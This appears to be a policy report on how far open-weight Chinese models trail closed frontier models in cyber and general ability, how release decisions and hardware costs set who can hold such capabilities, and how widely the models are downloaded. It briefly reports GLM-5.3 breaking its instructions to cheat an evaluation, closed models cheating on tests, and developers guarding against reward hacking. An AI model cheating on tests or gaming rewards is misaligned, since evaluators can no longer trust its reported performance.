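Two months later, CAISI put GLM-5.2 about six months behind. Open models may have been catching up, but CAISI had also changed its tests. The July assessment left out ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which V4 had scored 46 per cent in May, against 63 for Opus 4.6. Dropping a test on which Chinese models do badly would shorten the measured lag even if nothing else had changed.

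#### Cyber tests

AISI estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills, based on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its internal tests of models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months. But AISI cautioned that neither open model had matched Claude Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, which made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had ever seen.

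The two government institutes then tested Kimi K3 together, shortly before Moonshot published its weights. They found it better than GLM-5.2 but well below the most capable American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They did not estimate the lag in months, which was sensible because their overall cyber score for K3 came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks and had a wide margin of error.

CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model in an assessment published on 17 September, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The newest estimate of the lag comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch published on 16 October 2026. Barry reports that GLM-5.3 scored where the closed frontier had stood six to seven months earlier on a cyber-only version of Epoch's index.

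Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic suggest a shorter lag. They compare GLM-5.3's ability to build complete exploits with that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, so the lag on that skill would be between four and five months, compared with Epoch's six or seven. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was arguing that the release of GLM-5.3 was dangerous, which is a reason to prefer Epoch's figure for cyber ability as a whole. But the two findings can both be true, because a model may be more advanced in one cyber skill than in the rest.

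### Why the estimates disagree

#### Models are uneven

Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3, which eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported, illustrate this unevenness. On CyberGym, which tests vulnerability detection, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent, slightly above Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8, so that test alone would suggest no lag. On ExploitBench, which tests the building of working attacks, it scored 54.4 per cent, far below Mythos 5's 78.0.

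An average over many tests hides differences between skills, and it also depends on which tests are included. GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier on CAISI's cyber tests than on its tests overall. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on Epoch's benchmark for reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, a skill that gets less attention from developers. Cyber skill matters more for catastrophic risk than reasoning about furniture does, but skill in biology might too, and none of these estimates gives a separate lag for biology. AISI warns against extending its cyber results to other capabilities.

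#### Public tests and private ones

Developers can train for a public benchmark deliberately, or by accident if its questions and answers end up in the training data. Either way, the model's score then overstates what it can do on unfamiliar work. Epoch cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and suggests that open-weight developers try harder to score well on public ones.

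DeepSeek V4 seems to fit this pattern. CAISI calculated that V4 was about level with models two months older on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, but eight months behind on CAISI's own tests, which included private ones. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't have picked the ones that made V4 look bad. DeepSeek's technical paper, as quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, gives a wider gap than its chosen benchmarks suggest, saying that V4 trails the frontier "by approximately 3 to 6 months".

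The following scores are from CAISI's assessment of V4.

| Benchmark | Public or private | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Public | 32% | 46% | 71% |
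| PortBench (translating programs into other languages) | Private | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |

V4 does much worse, relative to the others, on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 than on the science and mathematics questions, but it does just as badly on CTF-Archive, which is public. Even strong models still fail many of the tasks in all three tests. The mathematics questions, by contrast, are now so easy for all these models that the scores barely differ. In July, GLM-5.2 scored above Mythos Preview on one mathematics test, by less than the margin of error, but scored about half as much on PortBench. So some of what looks like training for the test is probably the result of good models getting similar scores on easy tests.

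Test scores can also mislead when a model breaks the rules. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an evaluation by the security company Irregular in which the model violated its instructions. A test that checks only the final answer would count such a result as a success. Closed models cheat on tests too, so it isn't clear whether cheating makes the measured lag too short or too long.

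Tests can also underestimate open models. Someone who tests an open model through a third-party host may get a badly configured copy and conclude that the model is weak. CAISI ran V4 and GLM-5.2 on cloud servers it controlled and checked that it could reproduce some of the developers' published scores. It also used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, without which GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower. AISI says it made no special effort to get the most out of the open models and so probably underestimates them slightly.

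#### Short tasks and long attacks

GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's short cyber tasks, at all four levels of difficulty. Each task tests a particular skill, such as taking apart a program to see how it works. AISI used 70 tasks, ranging from some suited to a technically minded beginner to others suited to an expert with over ten years' experience, and gave each model five attempts at each task.

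The longer test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. A model has to carry out a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, an older model. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier even when it was released.

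A small difference between models on short tasks can become a large one on long attacks, because each extra step is another chance to fail. If the steps are independent, a model with a 95 per cent chance of completing each one will finish all 32 about 19 per cent of the time, while a model with a 99 per cent chance will finish about 72 per cent of the time. AISI can't tell whether the open models stalled because they lacked a specific cyber skill or because they lost track of a long plan. It treats this result as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

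Kimi K3 narrowed this gap within weeks. It reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps; one of them completed the attack in six of ten attempts and another in seven. None of the models faced active defenders, so these results are a better guide to how the models rank than to their chances against a well-protected company.

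These comparisons give every model the same number of tokens, which may favor the closed models. AISI put the cost of one full run at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker with $85 could run V4 about 70 times. Repeated attempts would help if success depends partly on luck, but not if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

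#### The models nobody outside has tested

All these estimates compare models that outsiders could test. Epoch warns that leading closed laboratories don't always release their most capable models, which would make its estimate of the gap too low. The newsletter Interconnects argues in *GLM-5.3* that Z.ai probably releases a model days after finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, and that this difference "massively flatters the Chinese labs".

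Release dates can understate the gap. An American company might finish a model three months before selling it, while a Chinese company publishes an equally good one as soon as it is ready. If the Chinese release comes four months after the American one, the Chinese company is seven months behind. Nobody outside the companies knows these delays, and they vary from model to model, so adding three months to every estimate would not correct for them.

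Government action can have the same effect. In June 2026 David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said that GLM-5.2 was as good as the "currently available models from OpenAI and Anthropic". Geo News reported that Washington was restricting Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models at the time, and that OpenAI had delayed the public rollout of GPT-5.6. Sacks was comparing models that customers could buy, and by that measure the gap had narrowed even though the Chinese models had not improved.

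### What keeps the lag short

Closed models keep improving, so open models have to improve about as fast to stay the same distance behind. Chinese developers manage this despite export controls on the best chips. American companies and officials attribute this largely to copying, while the developers point to their own research.

#### The accusations of distillation

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 it told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that DeepSeek was still doing so and that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about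 150,000 to DeepSeek. In April the White House also accused Chinese organisations of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

OpenAI and Anthropic know best who has used their services, but they compete with the companies they accuse and haven't released the records others would need to check their claims. Anthropic's figures are specific enough to suggest that some of the alleged use took place, but they are much less informative about how much it helped those companies.

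DeepSeek gave its most detailed answer in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. The company said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but its base model might have picked up some knowledge from them indirectly, because it had learned from web pages that included text generated by OpenAI's models. That is plausible for any company that trains on the web, but the answer covers only the models DeepSeek had built by then, and the accusations of 2026 concern later work.

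The number of exchanges doesn't show how much a model gained from distillation either. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens each, which is a guess, they would total 0.75 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the 33 trillion on which it trained V4. But they may still have mattered, because distillation is mostly useful in post-training, where a thousand good examples can make a large difference. Nor does the large volume at MiniMax show that its models owe most of their ability to Claude.

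#### The developers' own methods

Chinese developers publish a good deal about how they train their models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, for example, describes part of GLM-5.3's post-training. Z.ai used AI agents to build environments where the model could practice tasks. A separate grading agent checked that each task was solvable and scored the model's attempts. Z.ai built each grader without showing it the reference solution, and trusted its verdict only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. The company also looked for ways the model might earn rewards without doing the task.

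With this method, the model learns from its own attempts, so it doesn't need a stronger model to copy. The method also helps explain how Z.ai could announce GLM-5.3 just 59 days after publishing GLM-5.2, since Z.ai reused the base model and didn't have to repeat the pre-training. But the description comes from Z.ai, and it doesn't rule out the use of distilled examples elsewhere in post-training.

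Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, to help them find flaws in important software, so Z.ai should have had little chance to distil it. If Fasano and colleagues are right that GLM-5.3 has similar exploit-building abilities, Z.ai presumably achieved them some other way. It could have learned from other American models that were on general sale, but those had safeguards against this kind of work. One case is not proof, but it is some indirect evidence against the idea that Chinese developers can only reproduce what they can query.

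#### Chips and efficiency

Chinese developers also appear to get more from each unit of computation. Epoch AI's table includes estimates of the arithmetic operations used to train each model, but labels those for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

| Model | Released | Training computation (operations) | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
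| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the computation. It used about a quarter as much as GPT-4, a far weaker model. Even if the estimates for the closed models are wrong by a factor of two or three, the difference is large. Part of the difference comes from being developed later, when better methods are available to everybody.

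A developer that needs less computation can use fewer or worse chips. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the American export rules of the time, and used about 2.8 million chip-hours. That is within reach of many companies. Chip restrictions probably still hurt Chinese developers, because they also need chips for failed experiments, post-training and serving customers, which a figure for one training run does not include. The Council on Foreign Relations thought after V4's release that the gap might be widening.

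#### How much each one contributes

No published study has separated these causes. Low training costs can't be used to tell them apart, because distillation also saves computation by letting a model learn from a stronger model's outputs. Measuring distillation's contribution directly would require training the same model with and without the distilled examples. Only the developers could do that, since they publish the weights but not the training data.

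American companies now release their strongest models only to vetted customers, which may be the best indirect test of how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. If they depend on it heavily, the lag should grow. Barry's estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 is at the upper end of AISI's earlier range of four to seven, which might be an early sign of this. But the two estimates use different tests, and the closed models made an unusually large jump in April, so the lag would probably have grown even if nobody had been distilling.

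## How does one developer's release policy set the number of holders?

Until a developer publishes a model with a given capability, only a few organisations can hold one: the developers that have trained such a model, partners they have trusted with the file, and perhaps a thief. Once one developer publishes, anyone with suitable hardware can become a holder, even if every other developer keeps its models closed. The first developer to publish therefore decides when the number of holders jumps, though the size of the jump depends mostly on the cost of the hardware.

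### The first release sets the date

A short formula captures the timing. It is a simplification rather than an established result. Suppose that trainer i reaches some capability on date tᵢ and then waits for a time dᵢ before publishing the weights. The capability becomes public on the date

T = min (tᵢ + dᵢ),

where the minimum runs over all trainers. A trainer that never publishes has an infinite delay, so it never sets the date.

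In a hypothetical example, trainer A reaches a capability in month 0 and never publishes anything. Trainer B reaches it in month 5 and trainer C in month 7. The table shows what happens under different choices by B and C.

| B's choice | C's choice | Capability becomes public | Months gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | Publish at once | Month 5 | 0 |
| Wait one month | Publish at once | Month 6 | 1 |
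| Wait six months | Publish at once | Month 7 | 2 |
| Never publish | Publish at once | Month 7 | 2 |
| Wait six months | Wait six months | Month 11 | 6 |
| Never publish | Never publish | When another trainer arrives and publishes | Unknown |

Acting alone, B can delay public access to the capability by at most two months, because C is only two months behind. If B waits longer, it loses customers to C and the capability is public anyway. If C were a year behind, the same decision by B could delay public access by up to twelve months.

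How long one developer can delay the spread of a capability by withholding its weights depends on how far behind the next open-weight developer is. Epoch, CAISI and AISI instead measure how far open models lag behind the best closed ones. Even if that lag is long, several open-weight developers could reach the same capability within weeks of one another, and then none of them could delay its spread much alone.

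This gives B a convenient excuse, because it can truthfully say that C will publish soon and that its own release hardly matters. C can say the same about the next developer. Yet if both wait six months, they gain six months, three times what B could gain alone. They would need to trust each other, and every other open trainer would have to be at least as far behind.

Theft can also set the date. If a thief posts A's weights online, the capability is public on that day, whatever A's policy was.

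### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Selected organisations could use it for defence through Project Glasswing. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 25 August. If the two models are about equally good at building complete exploits, as Fasano and colleagues suggest, the public could download that capability 140 days after Anthropic announced it. Anthropic had set no end date for its restriction, so the timing depended on Z.ai's decision to publish.

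Anthropic's restraint still mattered. If it had published the weights in April, everyone with the hardware could have had the capability 140 days sooner. Fasano and colleagues say that Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had comparable models. (Anthropic runs the programme and has reason to present it as a success.)

Fixing a flaw takes time after it is found, though. Software makers usually have 90 days to release a patch, so those who learned of a flaw after 27 May would still have been within that period when GLM-5.3 became public. Users then have to install the patch, which many do late or never. Chmura expected attacks on known but unpatched flaws to increase for this reason.

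Z.ai's wait delayed open access to this level of capability by eleven days. How much longer Z.ai could have delayed it depends on how close the next open-weight developer was to matching GLM-5.3. In CAISI tests published by its parent standards agency, NIST, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with the 54.4 per cent that Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both scored zero on the exploit-building measure that Anthropic used for its comparison. At the end of October, Pogorelec reported that the security company Irregular had still not recorded a stronger result for any open-weight model than GLM-5.3's.

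That suggests Z.ai could have gained at least two months by holding back. It probably couldn't have gained years, because a competitor with enough chips and a similar training method might have built an equally capable model from the published GLM-5.2.

A cybersecurity column in Lawfare is more pessimistic about restraint. It argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everybody runs a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, because keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". The formula supports the same conclusion in the long run, since one willing publisher is enough to make a model widely available. But a delay of a few months can still be useful if defenders use it, and the column's own advice to improve security in government and business takes time to carry out.

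The date also depends on the capability. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen scenarios that each required a chain of dependent steps, such as using a foothold in one application to reach internal services and then other machines. The model completed three of them at least once. In separate tests, leading closed models completed nine of ten and twelve of twelve, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. The sets of scenarios were different sizes, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is large. The release of GLM-5.3 may have given the public the ability to build exploits but not to carry out multi-stage attacks reliably.

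It can be hard to tell when a trainer reached even a single capability. When Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws deliberately planted in open-source code, memorised code contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs it examined. A good score on such a test therefore doesn't establish whether the trainer has reached the capability. Irregular has seen closed models rely on memorised code too.

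### Who can run a copy

The size of a model's weights in bytes is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. At 4 bits, each weight takes half a byte. The table shows the result for models of different sizes, and how many Nvidia H200s (common data-centre chips with 141 GB of memory each) would hold the weights.

| Model | Total weights | Memory at 4 bits a weight | Fewest H200s for the weights alone |
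|---|---|---|---|
| A typical small model | 30 billion | 15 GB | One, or a single consumer graphics card |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 321 billion | 161 GB | Two |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 377 GB | Three |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Ten |

Real files are somewhat larger because developers keep some parts of a model at higher precision. K3's 1.56 terabytes would need twelve H200s, or two servers, since these chips usually come in servers of eight.

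A running model also needs working memory to store intermediate results for each token it has read, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. This store grows with the length of the text and the number of users. Yotta Labs (2026), a computing company, puts K3's total requirement at roughly 2 terabytes or more. It says that eight chips of 192 GB each are not realistic, since the weights would leave no room for anything else. Eight of Nvidia's newer B300s, which have about 288 GB each, do leave room, and the version of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card on Dell's section of Hugging Face lists a B300 server as compatible.

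A server like that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. A university department, a medium-sized company or a well-funded criminal group could buy one, but very few individuals could. GLM-5.3 needs less hardware. At 4 bits per weight, it would fit on half of an eight-chip H200 server with memory to spare. A desktop machine with 512 GB of memory could also load it, but would generate text more slowly.

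A smaller model can give more people more capability than the largest one. GLM-5.3 did better than K3 at building exploits and needs about a quarter of the memory. However, Moonshot trained K3 to work with 4-bit weights, while rounding another model's weights to lower precision after training may reduce its accuracy.

#### Renting the machines

Few people need to buy the hardware. Vast.ai, a marketplace for rented chips, advertises in *Kimi K3* that an eight-chip B300 server can run the model and that customers can rent this class of hardware on demand. At an assumed $5 per chip per hour, eight chips would cost $40 an hour, or $960 a day. Four H200s for GLM-5.3 would cost half as much at the same rate, which an individual could afford for a short project.

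Renting machines makes the user less independent, however, because their owner can end the rental and knows who is paying, unless the customer has lied. A customer who is cut off can still take the weights to another provider, which isn't possible with a closed model because its users never have the weights.

#### Smaller derivatives

Other people can shrink a model after its developer has published it. Large models of this kind consist of many small networks called experts, only a few of which process each token. K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 at a time, but all of them have to be in memory because any of them may be used. (The developer's model card gives 104 billion active weights per token. Some other accounts give about 50 billion, but the developer's figure is probably more reliable.)

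The experts are therefore an obvious place to save memory. The derivative *Kimi K2.6 REAM-25%* merges some experts in Moonshot's K2.6 and stores the weights at 4 bits. The full model takes about 555 GB, which leaves 9 GB free on four H200s, too little for useful work. The derivative takes about 422 GB and leaves 142 GB, enough for the model's maximum text length of 262,144 tokens. Its makers advise anyone with bigger hardware to use the original because its quality is higher.

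Needing four chips instead of eight is a modest saving, and too much merging makes the model noticeably worse. A model trained by distillation can be much smaller still, but it is usually weaker. Developers also publish small versions themselves, and these tend to spread more widely. By 2 September, people had downloaded GLM-5.3-Flash almost five times as often as the full model, according to *GLM-5.3*.

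A capability therefore becomes public in stages. Organisations with a server or two can hold it once someone publishes a large model that has it. People with an ordinary graphics card must wait until someone produces a small model that is just as good at the task, and the large model's developer does not control when that happens.

### One copy and thousands of copies

A holder of a model may not be able to use it on a large scale. Moonshot recommends clusters of at least 64 chips for serving K3 to customers, according to the hosting company Northflank, and hasn't published a minimum for anyone else. One server can work on several requests at once, so a holder can pursue more tasks than it has servers, though each extra task takes up working memory and slows the others.

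At the assumed rental price, a thousand B300 servers would cost $40,000 an hour, or nearly a million dollars a day, and providers might not rent 8,000 chips to a customer they don't know. Large technology companies and some governments have that much computing power, but most criminal groups don't.

Publishing a model's weights gives a small group the same skill as a large company, but not the capacity to do as much work. How much this difference matters depends on the task. An attacker who wants one way into one company may need only one copy and some patience, since the copy can keep trying overnight. Searching all widely used software for flaws, or deceiving a million people in individual conversations, takes many copies or a long time.

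A customer of a hosted model, by contrast, can start thousands of sessions without owning any chips, but the host can see those sessions and close the account. Someone planning serious harm would have to work either at scale under observation or privately on a small scale, unless they could pay for a large private cluster.

### Cheaper training adds trainers

The list of trainers, treated as fixed so far, actually grows because training a model of any given ability gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) analyses how this changes who can reach which capabilities.

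They write p for a model's performance and i for the money its trainer invests in computing. Better hardware turns the same money into more operations, and better algorithms turn the same operations into more performance. Combining the two gives

p = f(i),

where the function f rises over time, so that every level of investment produces more performance next year than it does this year.

This lets more actors afford a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also lets each actor get a better model for the same money, which they call the performance effect. The actors with the most money benefit from the performance effect too, so they can stay ahead while others reach the leaders' earlier level.

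Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three actors: a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. At first none of them can train a model with some capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to do so, then the company, and finally the individual. By the time the individual can, the large investor can train models well beyond X.

The cost of training a model to a given level of performance can fall quickly. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power available per dollar doubled about every two years, while the computation needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. Together, those rates cut the cost by a factor of nearly 13 in two years. At that pace, a model that cost $200 million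 to train would cost about $16 million two years later and a little over $1 million after four. These figures are only illustrative, because language models may not follow the same rates as image classifiers.

Even if every existing trainer kept a capability closed permanently, new trainers would eventually reach it, and one of them might publish the weights. Keeping it closed would probably still delay its spread by years, whereas publication would end that delay at once. Pilz and colleagues therefore recommend that developers give weights only to responsible researchers.

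In 2023, before the Chinese releases, Pilz and colleagues observed that leading developers were becoming more secretive about their methods, so advances spread mainly through leaks, staff changes and independent discovery. This is less true now that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have published many of their methods. Their openness should strengthen the access effect, because a new trainer needs to discover less for itself. But the richest companies have kept increasing their spending, which widens their lead. Pilz and colleagues expected this, noting that GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million.

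#### Whether a lead protects anyone

A company that stays ahead could use its better model to defend against people using weaker ones. It might find and repair flaws before attackers can exploit them, as Anthropic tried to do through Glasswing. Pilz and colleagues point out that even if models stopped improving, the company could run more copies, or faster ones.

A defender's lead helps only where defence is feasible. For example, a very good model for predicting how proteins behave might not find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a slightly worse one. The danger then depends on whether the attacker's model is good enough to do the harm, and the defender's lead doesn't help much. Some dangerous biological models also need relatively little computation to train, so the largest investors wouldn't necessarily build them first.

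The same problem arises if a model is dangerous because nobody can control it. A careful company might recognise the danger and refuse to deploy its model. But as training gets cheaper, more developers can build something similar, and it becomes more likely that one of them will be careless.

### Why the most permissive trainer decides for everyone

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) argues that when any one member of a group can take a step that affects everybody, the member most optimistic about the step decides, and the group acts too often. The paper's example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits and hadn't, but their restraint made no difference once he did.

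Their model assumes that everyone means well. Each of N agents estimates the true value V of some step, such as publishing a dangerous model, and takes it if the estimate is above zero. The estimates contain random errors. If V is negative and each agent has a probability p of wrongly thinking it positive, the probability that at least one of them acts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Suppose that releasing a model has a true value, V, of −1, and that agents' errors in estimating V follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent then mistakenly releases the model about 16 per cent of the time. The probability that at least one agent does so is about 50 per cent with four agents and 87 per cent with twelve. More than a dozen Chinese organisations publish powerful models, so a harmful release would be likely even if each judged the risks well most of the time.

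The curse concerns whether anyone acts, while the earlier formula also covers when they act. In both, the outcome depends on the most extreme member of the group, and the average member's caution makes no difference.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents can share their information and try to agree, or submit to a vote. Each agent can also become more cautious on its own, by asking what it would mean if it alone wanted to act. In one version of the model, a lone agent should act on any estimate above zero, but each of four agents should act only on an estimate above 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people are wrong to think the curse afflicts any group, because agents who allow for it can largely avoid it.

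There is also a dispute about whether unilateral action is usually bad. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites a concession in the original paper by Bostrom and colleagues, that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons, so the curse happened to push them in the right direction.

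For AI models, whether having many independent trainers is an advantage depends on whether a particular release does more good than harm. If it does more good, having many trainers helps, since one of them will probably publish even if the rest are too timid. Most open-weight models so far may well belong in this category. The unilateralist's curse is a concern for the releases that do more harm, and no trainer can be sure beforehand which those are.

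#### Trainers have their own interests

Bostrom and colleagues assume that agents care only about the common good and differ only in their estimates. But AI companies also publish to win customers, sell cloud computing or build a reputation. The most permissive developer may therefore understand the risk and publish anyway, because it gets the benefits while others bear most of the harm. Telling such a company to allow for its own overconfidence won't help much, but changing what it earns from publication might.

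#### Trainers copy each other

The model also assumes that agents err independently, but AI developers watch one another closely, as the spread of permissive licences after R1 showed. If twelve trainers all copied one leader's judgement, they would in effect make one decision, and the probability of a harmful release would be 16 per cent instead of 87. Imitation can also spread caution, though there is little sign so far that other developers have adopted Z.ai's delay for testing.

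Copying also affects how soon trainers reach a capability. A trainer that publishes its weights and methods helps others build the next model sooner. A closed trainer can also help them if they can distil its hosted model. In the formula, a closed trainer's publication date is set to infinity, but its decisions about hosted access may affect how soon an open trainer reaches the capability, by bringing that date forward.

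#### Governments can intervene

A government can forbid a company to publish a model, or make it wait. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* describes suggestions by some American officials that they would impose export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation.

National rules only partly solve the problem, as Bostrom and colleagues note. If each country decides for itself, the country with the most favorable view of a risky step is the most likely to allow it, so the unilateralist's curse recurs among governments. In the formula, a government can lengthen the delays of the trainers it controls, but the date then depends on the earliest release anywhere else. Because Chinese companies make the strongest open models of 2026, the Chinese government could move that date much further than the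 US government could.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). After 25 August, neither the Commerce Department nor Z.ai could have disabled GLM-5.3 for all its users.

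## Who has taken up the Chinese models?

Chinese developers have led the market for open-weight models since the second half of 2025 by almost every available measure. The number of organisations using their models is much harder to determine, because users don't have to report downloading them. The usual statistics count downloads, derivatives and traffic through a single marketplace, and each can be high even if few people are involved.

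### Downloads from Hugging Face

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. Most of the Chinese downloads, 942 million, were of Alibaba's Qwen models.

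China's share of the total in these figures is 56 per cent. Three other counts of the same site were lower. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) had access to internal download records for their count in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) used the public dashboard that accompanies that paper, and Hugging Face (2026) made the third count.

| Count | Downloads included | Chinese share |
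|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | August 2024 to August 2025, models created in that year | 17% |
| Praas and colleagues | 2025, up to a year after each model's release | Over 45% |
| Hugging Face | Year to March 2026 | 41% |
| Lambert and Brand | November 2023 to March 2026, language models only | 56% |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how downloads are credited. Longpre and colleagues, whose ranking gives China 17 per cent, credited each download to whoever had uploaded the file. By that rule, the American share was only 15.8 per cent, while 34 per cent of downloads were credited to individuals with no affiliation and 24 per cent to international or online groups. The most popular uploader, with 16 per cent, was a community group that repackages other developers' models. Crediting those downloads to the original developers would presumably raise China's share a good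 deal. Lambert and Brand also left out image generators, including Stable Diffusion, a popular European model.

The House committees that investigated Chinese models in 2026 also gave a figure of 41 per cent for the previous year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). This matches Hugging Face's figure from March, so it was probably eight months old when the committees published it.

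Alibaba's own claims are larger. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. But the Google and Meta figures cover only Hugging Face. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), published by the Chinese trade promotion body CCPIT, describes the 3 billion as a cumulative total across all platforms, including China's ModelScope. It puts Qwen's 2026 downloads on Hugging Face at about 2.045 billion, which is still nearly five times Google's total.

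### Why a download is not a user

Lambert and Brand count any request to Hugging Face's file servers as a download, whether it comes from a person or a program. A company that rents a new server every morning and has it fetch the model therefore adds a download every day. Software projects also fetch small models automatically to test their code. Longpre and colleagues cite vLLM, a program for running models, whose tests kept downloading Meta's tiny OPT-125M although hardly anyone used it. Longpre's team tried to correct for this by counting at most one download per user per day and, in most of their analysis, ignoring models more than a year old. But a user who fetches the same model every day would still count 365 times in a year.

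Hugging Face's download counts can also understate use. A company can download a model once, store it and run it on a thousand servers. Cloud providers keep their own copies too, so their customers may never appear in the counts.

Small models also get most of the downloads. According to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*, models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83 per cent of downloads from repositories that state a size, and models with more than 100 billion account for about 1 per cent. Many of the small models can't hold a conversation. One of them, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, only turns text into lists of numbers so that software can search it, and it had about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months.

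Smaller Chinese models also tend to be downloaded more. By 23 May 2026, one of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 2 billion weights, had 207 million downloads, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, with roughly a trillion, had 11.7 million. Alibaba's lead over Moonshot comes from small, convenient models. Among models with more than 250 billion weights, DeepSeek has the largest share of downloads, at 47 per cent.

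### Derivatives and research papers

A derivative is better evidence of use than a download, because someone had to modify the original model to make it. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counted over 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face in March 2026. By August there were 151,448, growing by around 200 a day, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. Google's models had 82,506. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for Qwen.

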